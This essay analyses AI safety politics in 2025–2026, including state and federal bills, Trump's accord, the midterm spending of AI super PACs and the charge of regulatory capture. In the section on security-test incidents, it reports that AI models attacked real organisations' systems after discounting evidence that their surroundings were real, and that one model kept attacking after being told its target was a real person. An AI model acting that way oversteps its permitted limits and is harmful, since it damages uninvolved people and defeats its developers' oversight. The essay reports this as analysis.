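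The vote left California and New York free to legislate. After his veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener used their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the stricter RAISE Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law.

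| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No release if the risk of grave harm is unreasonable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 30 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation | $30 million | $3 million |

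Safety groups lost the same provision in both states. A developer must now say how it will judge whether a model is too dangerous, but no state official can block its release. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's compulsory audits, though it goes further than the promises made at Seoul because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published plan.

SB 53 also influenced the wording of later federal bills. It applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft uses the same revenue threshold and the same casualty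 and damage figures. Congress would probably have set some threshold anyway, but it is unlikely to have chosen these exact numbers independently, so the match is good evidence that a state law the community had worked for shaped the federal draft.

### The price of a national law

The Obernolte-Trahan draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot override a state law, so the administration needed Congress. Trahan's office said that the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

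Safety groups liked parts of the bill but not its override of state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the override. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding the states a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

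The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it provides for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill therefore brought back the audits that California had dropped, but it also brought back the override.

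This resembles the EFF's choice over CALEA in 1994, when Jerry Berman bargained for concessions and other privacy groups refused. Carson's side can point out that Congress has seldom passed technology laws quickly, and that a weak national standard might last far longer than three years. But no state has the federal government's access to classified intelligence or its power over foreign policy, and the companies are unlikely to accept strict national rules unless they get relief from 50 sets of state rules. The groups' resistance has preserved the state laws, though it has also deprived the most developed federal bill of support.

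### Europe's delay and Washington's drafts

The EU meanwhile postponed part of its AI Act. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and European industry had complained about the cost. Civil liberties groups opposed the delay, which affected the protections that matter most to AI ethics researchers. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to the safety community, had already applied since August 2025.

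In the United States, attention to AI safety rose sharply in September 2026. Amodei and other company heads called for a slowdown, and the public learned that models had broken into real computer systems during tests. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described these warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Trump called the fears a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost America its lead over China.

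Legislators had no shortage of proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) listed several with sponsors from both parties:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, including for loss of control. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.
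- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order shutdowns.
- Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating another bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would give companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws.

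None of the proposals in Congress had enough support. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". Two weeks later, the Senate negotiators told them that talks were at a standstill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two senators each asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which any single member can block. Another senator's objection stopped John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*), and a Republican objection stopped a bill by Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Because one objection was enough, these defeats are weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone.

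In September 2026 the community's allies therefore had five or six proposals ready. They agreed that testing was needed but disagreed about who should do it, who could stop a release and whether state laws should remain in force. Baumgartner and colleagues found similar divisions among other advocates of change.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, went much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Campaigners had asked for a similar prohibition in an open letter a year earlier. The bill has not come to a vote, and Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that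 builds better AI. Like a treaty against autonomous weapons, the Act would depend on substantial new institutions. It would need a new department, inspections and probably agreements with other countries.

### The White House's changing line

In June 2026 Trump signed an order for federal agencies to review new frontier models if companies agreed. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he told an audience that he would never stifle the technology, and then signed an accord on AI risks with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk.

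The companies that signed the accord agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and have a committee of each company's board read the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, so the president and the companies are at least on record as accepting outside audits. Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

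On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. The task force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and AI companies, but its stated aim is to keep America in the lead. In November Reuters reported that Trump said he did not mind guardrails. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that he said his government opposed any form of robust regulation.

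By the five levels, the community has the president's attention and a small influence on how the issue is framed. He now speaks of risks that need managing, which he did not do in mid-September. No formal decision binds anyone yet.

### Whether the incidents worked like Blaze's attack

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covered four cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

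The mistake by the engineers who set up the tests is a poor explanation by itself, at least for one model. The AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July and later replayed it, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person. The rate of attack did not fall.

Like Blaze's result, the incidents showed that a system did not behave as the people behind it intended. But Blaze's attack was an argument against the specific government plan he was testing, while the incidents supported adopting some new rule without favoring any particular one. Any laboratory with the right card could also repeat Blaze's test, whereas outsiders learned of most of the incidents from the companies whose models had caused them.

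The timing suggests that the incidents drew attention. In October Democratic leaders of House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases of their AI acting in ways its designers did not intend. Experts cited the incidents as a reason to distrust the White House accord. The United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though Trump said soon afterwards that he saw little reason to cooperate.

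The effect on decisions is harder to find. Trump had ordered voluntary reviews in June, before the disclosures. The accord came after the disclosures, but it also followed the company heads' warnings and came five weeks before an election in which voters were worried about AI. Most of its contents predated the incidents. Blaze also had an easier task, because weak sales helped to end Clipper, while an inspection regime can't be created by refusing to buy a product.

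### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The Associated Press counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will control its committees and can compel company executives to testify.

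*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes the party's plans. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and she wants a law making clear that companies can be liable when AI systems act harmfully. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent regulator. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, named electricity costs from data centres among his priorities, which shows that AI can reach the decision agenda even when the issue of loss of control does not.

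Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within a few months, with compulsory testing and approval for the most powerful models. On the morning after the vote he thought that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a Senate debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house:

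67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators

290 − 261 = 29 Republican representatives

A strong law probably depends on Trump signing it. Hashim thought he might, because he hates losing and because companies would soften their opposition as they prepared for a possible Democratic president in 2028. Two weeks after that forecast, Trump made a statement against robust regulation, which makes his signature less likely. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which would make a veto harder.

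Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that her party cannot wait until 2028. Hashim also wants strong rules but doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests over data centres. A Reuters poll in October found that most voters wanted new regulation, but this may not have determined how they voted. Members of Congress who think it didn't will feel less pressure to act than Trahan hopes.

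### Explaining the reversal

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, Kalish (2025) argues that great-power competition kept a community with many attributes of an epistemic community from having lasting influence in either country. American officials were receptive under Biden but then returned to treating AI as a strategic asset. Chinese officials endorsed ethical principles and brought experts into official institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

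There is plenty of evidence that rivalry with China matters, since Johnson and Trump both cite it, but it explains less well when things changed. The rivalry was already intense in 2023, when Washington was restricting chip exports, yet both countries signed the Bletchley declaration that year. Rivalry also doesn't explain why China requires companies to register many chatbots with the government before the public can use them, which slows its own developers. That rule makes more sense as censorship. The ABM Treaty shows that rivals can limit a weapon when each believes that the other's restraint depends on its own.

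A change of government best explains what happened in Washington in 2025. It fits the timing, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that the president's position predicted outcomes better than any lobbying resource. But it does not explain why California's Democratic governor vetoed a fellow Democrat's bill before the presidential election, or why Britain's Labour government, which had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name.

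Industry opposition explains the content of the laws better than anything else. In both California and New York, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was dropped after companies objected, and the remaining requirements were mostly things the leading companies had already promised to do. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which gave the community an economic ally like those in the successful campaigns over commercial products. But industry does not always get its way. Large technology investors supported the proposed ban on state laws, which lost 99 to 1, and in September 2026 some of the most powerful companies in the world asked for regulation and did not get it.

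The community's own choices made its gains easy to reverse. Its members worked for an executive order and voluntary commitments. These took months to win, and the next president revoked the order with one signature. Members also defined dangerous models by computing power and cost, which are easy to measure, but that definition was Newsom's stated reason for the veto. In Washington, their disagreement with the sponsors over state laws helped keep the FRONTIER Act from gathering support. Some of these choices were forced on them. Biden could not have got a licensing law through a divided Congress in 2023, and an order that lasted 15 months may have been worth having, because the American institute developed under it.

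### Work inside the civil service

Open letters and summits changed what ministers talked about, but only for about as long as the ministers stayed interested. Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argues that the community should plan for interest to rise and fall. She recommends making the case for AI safety more widely, preparing proposals for when an incident revives concern, and looking for policies that also serve a government's other aims, such as giving governments the staff and tools to understand new models, or preparing for cyberattacks on essential services.

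Officials do most of that work. Ministers decide whether to regulate, but civil servants usually draft the definition of a dangerous model, choose the tests and decide which incidents a company has to report. These details attract little publicity and are hard for a new government to notice, let alone reverse. The experiment on veterans' bills is consistent with this.

The government AI institutes are the best evidence that testing work can survive a change in political language. Britain's survived a change of government in 2024 and was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in 2025. An advocate who had spent those years defending the word "safety" would have lost, but the institute's researchers kept running tests, and officials elsewhere now rely on their published findings.

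Officials still depended on public statements, since without the warnings of 2023 Sunak might have had no reason to pay for an institute. American civil servants are also less secure than British ones, because a president can fire agency heads and move their work. Trahan said in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Within three weeks, Trump had put the director of national intelligence in charge of the new task force.

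Officials who test models also need the power to act on what they find, and in Britain only Parliament can give it to them.

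## Funders, allies and the charge of regulatory capture

People who want legislatures to regulate AI companies usually need money and allies, and the AI safety community now has both. But its best-known corporate donor, Anthropic, builds some of the most advanced AI models and would have to obey the laws it is paying others to promote.

Opponents call this regulatory capture, meaning that industry influence leads to policy that serves private interests against the public interest. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had used the term again for a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

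The accusation rests on a short argument:

1. AI companies fund safety advocacy.
2. The rules that the advocates want would cost those companies' rivals more than the companies themselves.
3. The rules therefore serve the companies instead of the public.

### Who pays for the advocacy

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). Public First Action also runs a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its leader, Brad Carson, opposed the federal override of state laws. Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money.

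Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit Public First Action from spending its gift on elections. By 30 September, Public First Action had supplied about $23 million of the $29 million raised by the network's Democratic and Republican super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Even if none of that was Anthropic's, the company's gift could cover the non-profit's other costs and free other donors' money for campaigns. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened, because the law does not require the non-profit to name its donors. In April, Anthropic was its only publicly known donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

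AI companies were late to fund the AI safety field, and most safety groups do not depend on their money. For most of the past decade the field's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to safety research, led that round.

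The community's main beliefs are also older than Anthropic. Bostrom described his paperclip machine 18 years before the company existed, so Anthropic's money cannot have created the worry, though it can still affect which remedies get a well-funded campaign.

AI money also funds the main rival network, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats the two sides as one problem. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from a small group of AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, and describes all of it as an attempt to buy influence over how the government regulates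 the donors.

### Fixed costs and exemptions

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. Many costs of obeying a rule are the same for a large company and a small one. Suppose that writing a safety plan, hiring auditors and reporting incidents costs $5 million a year:

5 ÷ 50 = 10 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million

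5 ÷ 500 = 1 per cent for one that earns $500 million

5 ÷ 50,000 = 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion

California's SB 53 avoids the worst of this problem by reserving its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amodei made this point in his October 2025 reply to Sacks, and added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. His reply addresses the charge about start-ups but not the burden on a company just above the threshold, which in this example pays a share of its revenue a hundred times larger than its giant competitor does.

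Sacks's argument is stronger against other proposals. A rule requiring models to pass safety tests before release would burden open-weight developers most, because nobody can recall open weights. Anthropic, which sells closed models, would gain from such a rule and from the crackdown on distillation it wants.

If safety rules mainly protected the leading companies, those companies would probably support them. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Brockman became one of the largest donors to the campaign against strict rules. A defender of Sacks could argue that Anthropic wants rules that it already follows but its rivals don't. That argument has some merit, but OpenAI and Google had also promised to publish safety plans before SB 53 required them.

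### Baptists and bootleggers

If Anthropic would gain from regulation, its position would be a common one, for reasons the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked for American regulators, explained in 1983. Some southern states banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also enriched the bootleggers. Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and company heads who wanted a protected market as the bootleggers.

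Yandle's idea helps explain how a rule passes, but a rule that pleases bootleggers may still be good. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and the treaty that phased them out still protected the ozone layer.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through a particular mechanism. Evidence that a rule benefits companies is therefore not enough to prove capture, since they may not have brought it about. Successful lobbying is not enough either, since the resulting rule may benefit the public. The paper lists 15 mechanisms of influence, including donations, direct advocacy, public relations and the "revolving door" through which people move between industry and government.

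Sacks has good evidence of a mechanism for regulatory capture, since Anthropic lobbies and donates openly, but less evidence of a bad outcome. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, and it is hard to see how that harms the public.

The changes that companies won to state laws, above all the removal of the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, are a more plausible case of regulatory capture. If the ban would have protected people at a reasonable cost, its removal meets both parts of the definition. Newsom's argument that SB 1047 regulated the wrong models is a reason to doubt that the ban would have done so.

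Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Their main worry was that capture would leave regulation weak, missing or lopsided. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by choosing which risks officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned companies' influence on academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information that governments need. The sample is small and limited to people willing to talk about industry influence, so it is better evidence of which mechanisms experts recognise than of how common those mechanisms are.

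Wei and colleagues also doubt that some corporate accusations of capture are sincere, citing Andreessen and his firm among the examples. An accuser's interest does not make the accusation false, just as Anthropic's interest does not make its warnings about AI false.

Safety advocates are more exposed to cultural capture than to bribery. Wei and colleagues use the term for officials' tendency to accept more readily the views of people they know, admire or consider part of their own group. Many safety researchers have worked at AI companies, have friends there and need the companies' permission to test closed models. They may come to regard whatever a friendly company can accept as the reasonable limit of regulation. Anthropic obtained changes to SB 1047 in 2024, before it became a large political donor. The groups it now funds might find a similar request harder to refuse.

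### What company insiders add

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They asked it to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

Employees know things that outsiders don't, such as how fast the research is moving and how unreleased models behave. Their involvement also makes it harder to dismiss the worry as ignorance of the technology, which helps the whole community establish its expertise.

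Working at an AI company has disadvantages too. Many employees hold shares in the company, so critics can suspect them of wanting rules that suit it, or of advertising how powerful its products are. They also cannot always speak freely. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise it. The company then dropped the practice. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public about AI risks, and six of them signed anonymously. SB 53 now protects some employees who report serious dangers.

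Staff have the most leverage over their own employers, as Google employees did when they opposed Project Maven. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government to act, so its signatories could not threaten to withhold anything the government needed, and critics could point out that the signatories were still building the technology. A smaller effort by tech workers got a quicker result when Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after they pressured him, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). AI money had also become unpopular with voters by then, which gave him another reason to withdraw.

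Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

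This is the plan Sacks called regulatory capture in late 2026. Parts of it fit the charge, because risk assessments and resident evaluators are fixed costs that a rich company with a safety team can absorb easily. The waiting period fits it badly, because only companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, would have to wait. American competitors would face the same delay when they reached the same point, so the companies' ranking might not change much. Foreign competitors would not have to wait. If their models are four to seven months behind, as the AI Security Institute estimated for open models' cyber skills, one delay of two to three months would use up about 30 to 75 per cent of the lead. A company whose only aim was to stay ahead would be unlikely to propose such a delay.

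Company heads can get a president's attention more easily than any non-profit can. But when they warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, people ask why they are still building it, and some conclude the warning is marketing. Safety groups that repeat the warning then have to explain the companies' behavior as well.

### What each side spent in 2026

Leading the Future said in the spring that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but it spent far less than that on candidates. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political money, counts $37.6 million for the network. Gage uses Transformer's data from 6 November and gives only $27.9 million for the industry's side. The two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count. Public First's Democratic and Republican super PACs had spent $26.4 million on the whole election by 1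 December, according to Transformer's tracker, whose page on *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) covers the Republican one. So even if all their money had gone on primaries, Leading the Future must have spent about

50.7 − 26.4 = $24.3 million

on them. It spent roughly another $10 million on the general election, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, which makes at least $34 million. The higher estimate is therefore the better one.

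Public First's allies included super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Gage puts the pro-regulation side's total spending at $44.4 million, so it probably outspent the industry's side on candidates even though it had raised much less.

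These totals should hardly change, because super PACs must report large purchases of campaign advertising within a day or two. Their post-election reports, which were due to the Federal Election Commission by 3 December, are more useful for identifying late donors. They will not show who else gave to Public First Action or to Build American AI, the non-profit attached to Leading the Future.

The two networks' largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost despite $15 million from Public First, more than half of what its two partisan super PACs spent in the whole election. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

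| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Public First spent $15.0m for Alex Bores; Leading the Future spent $8.2m against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent $4.8m for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (Republican); Guardrails Alliance against | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican); Guardrails Alliance against | Buckhout lost |
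| California 34th | Leading the Future for Jimmy Gomez (Democrat); Guardrails Alliance against | Gomez lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First spent $0.9m for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| California 11th | Public First for Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Wiener won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First spent $0.6m against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
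| Ohio 7th | Public First spent $0.6m for Brian Poindexter (Democrat) | Poindexter won |
| Pennsylvania 7th | Public First spent $0.3m for Bob Brooks (Democrat) | Brooks won |
| Texas 35th | Public First spent $1.5m for Carlos De La Cruz (Republican) | De La Cruz lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First spent $1.0m for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Marques lost |
| Texas 9th | Public First spent $0.9m for Alexandra Mealer (Republican) | Mealer lost |
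| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $0.3m for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

The table leaves out most of the safe seats, where Leading the Future put much of its money. Overall win rates mean little because they include safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors used as a model for their own. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

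### Why the wave hides the effect of money

Gage reports that Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. In a year like that, a group that opposes Republicans in close races will look powerful whether or not its advertisements persuade anyone. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together could boast that all 11 of their general-election targets lost. Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, was on both lists, so they had ten targets, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine already had a 90 per cent chance of losing, the chance that all nine would lose with no help from the advertisements was

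0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

or 39 per cent. It was really higher than that, because a national swing moves all the races together. Husted also shows how many other causes were at work, since the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to help him and he lost anyway.

Public First's record is more informative because it supported candidates from both parties on the same issue. Of the candidates in the table whom it helped in the general election, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If its money or its position on AI had decided these races, party should have mattered less. Leading the Future's losses in Montana, North Carolina and South Carolina are equally weak evidence that its money backfired, because all three candidates were Republicans.

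Gomez's defeat in California is harder to attribute to the wave because he was a Democrat. He lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, and her supporters may have had many reasons besides AI to vote against him.

Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two big networks' advertisements largely avoided AI, so even a clear effect of the advertisements would reveal little about what voters think of it. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, an advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate for having fought Trump's movement. In Texas, another advertisement called a Republican candidate a "MAGA warrior".

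A political observer told Fortune (2026) that campaign spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's attack on Bores showed legislators that leading on AI regulation could bring well-funded opposition. If some of them stayed quiet as a result, the spending had an effect that election results would not show. Wiener's victory is a signal in the opposite direction, because he wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53.

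To measure the effect, a researcher could compare attacked candidates with similar ones in similar districts whom the networks ignored, and check whether the attacked candidates did worse than expected from the national swing. The comparison would be imperfect, because the networks chose their targets partly by guessing who was likely to lose.

### Agreeing without agreeing why

Voters expressed a clearer opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Of the 41 local ballot measures on them in November, 40 went against the industry, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Nearly 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, voted to write a ban into its charter, and Perry, Ohio, put limits on companies that want tax breaks, according to the Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

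Opponents of data centres worry mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and few campaign about loss of control over AI. Safety groups might still work with them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people back the same measure for different reasons without trying to settle them. The classic example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, in which governments with opposed ideologies agreed on a list of rights but not on why people had them.

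Stix and Maas proposed such agreements to AI researchers who were divided over whether to focus on present harms or long-term dangers. In their view, these agreements are appropriate only when the underlying disagreement is hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent. They also think many trade-offs between the two groups are exaggerated, since a society that handles surveillance or job losses badly will be less able to deal with more powerful systems later.

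Both conditions hold in late 2026, since nobody will soon settle how likely extinction is and a new Congress meets in January. But they only show when such an agreement is worth trying. The agreement also has to last through the drafting of a law.

The table gives a rough judgement of where most people in each group stand.

| Demand | Safety groups | AI ethics researchers | Unions | Conservative critics of tech firms | Data centre opponents |
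|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep state AI laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Not their issue |
| Make companies liable for harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Not their issue |
| Independent tests of the strongest models | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not their issue |
| Limits on AI in hiring and at work | Low priority | Yes | Yes | Split | Not their issue |
| Local limits on data centres | Split | Mostly | Split | Split | Yes |
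| A ban on superintelligence | Split | Mostly sceptical | Low priority | Split | Not their issue |

The widest agreement is on keeping state laws. In 2025, a mixed opposition defeated the proposed ten-year ban on state regulation. Each group could defend the law it cared about without persuading the others that this law mattered most. This kind of agreement works well for blocking a proposal because the partners only have to oppose it.

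Agreement on testing is shallower because the partners want to test for different things. Safety groups want to know whether a model can help make a weapon or escape control, while ethics researchers want to know whether it treats people unfairly. A law could require both kinds of test, but an agency with a limited budget would have to choose, and the partners would then disagree about which tests should come first.

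Unions are already working with part of the safety movement. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and a professors' association, and it campaigns for both safety rules and workers' rights. But unions are divided on data centres because building workers want the construction jobs. The teachers' federation has also accepted money from AI companies, announcing a training academy in 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

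Conservatives who distrust technology companies also demand liability and, in some cases, testing, as Josh Hawley's bill shows. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed the 2025 letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Sean Spicer (2026), Trump's first press secretary, wants Republicans to turn the president's accord with AI companies into law so that they can win the issue by 2028. Safety groups could accept his bill whatever his motive, since it might make outside audits compulsory. But Republicans who want a national law often want it to override state laws, and the widest agreement in the table breaks down over that question.

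Data centre opponents have the most votes behind them but the least in common with safety groups. Their measures are a strong sign of what people will accept near their homes, though campaigners probably chose towns where they expected to win. A local ban may slow AI development if companies run short of sites, or it may only move construction to another county or country. Some safety campaigners welcome any delay, while others would prefer a few large data centres that governments can inspect.

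The safety community's funding makes this alliance even harder. Anthropic needs data centres to train its models, so a group that depends on Anthropic has a reason to avoid opposing them, though that is the most popular cause in AI politics. Guardrails Alliance, whose stated goal is to "make AI money politically toxic", attacks Leading the Future, but voters who accept its argument may object to Public First's money too.
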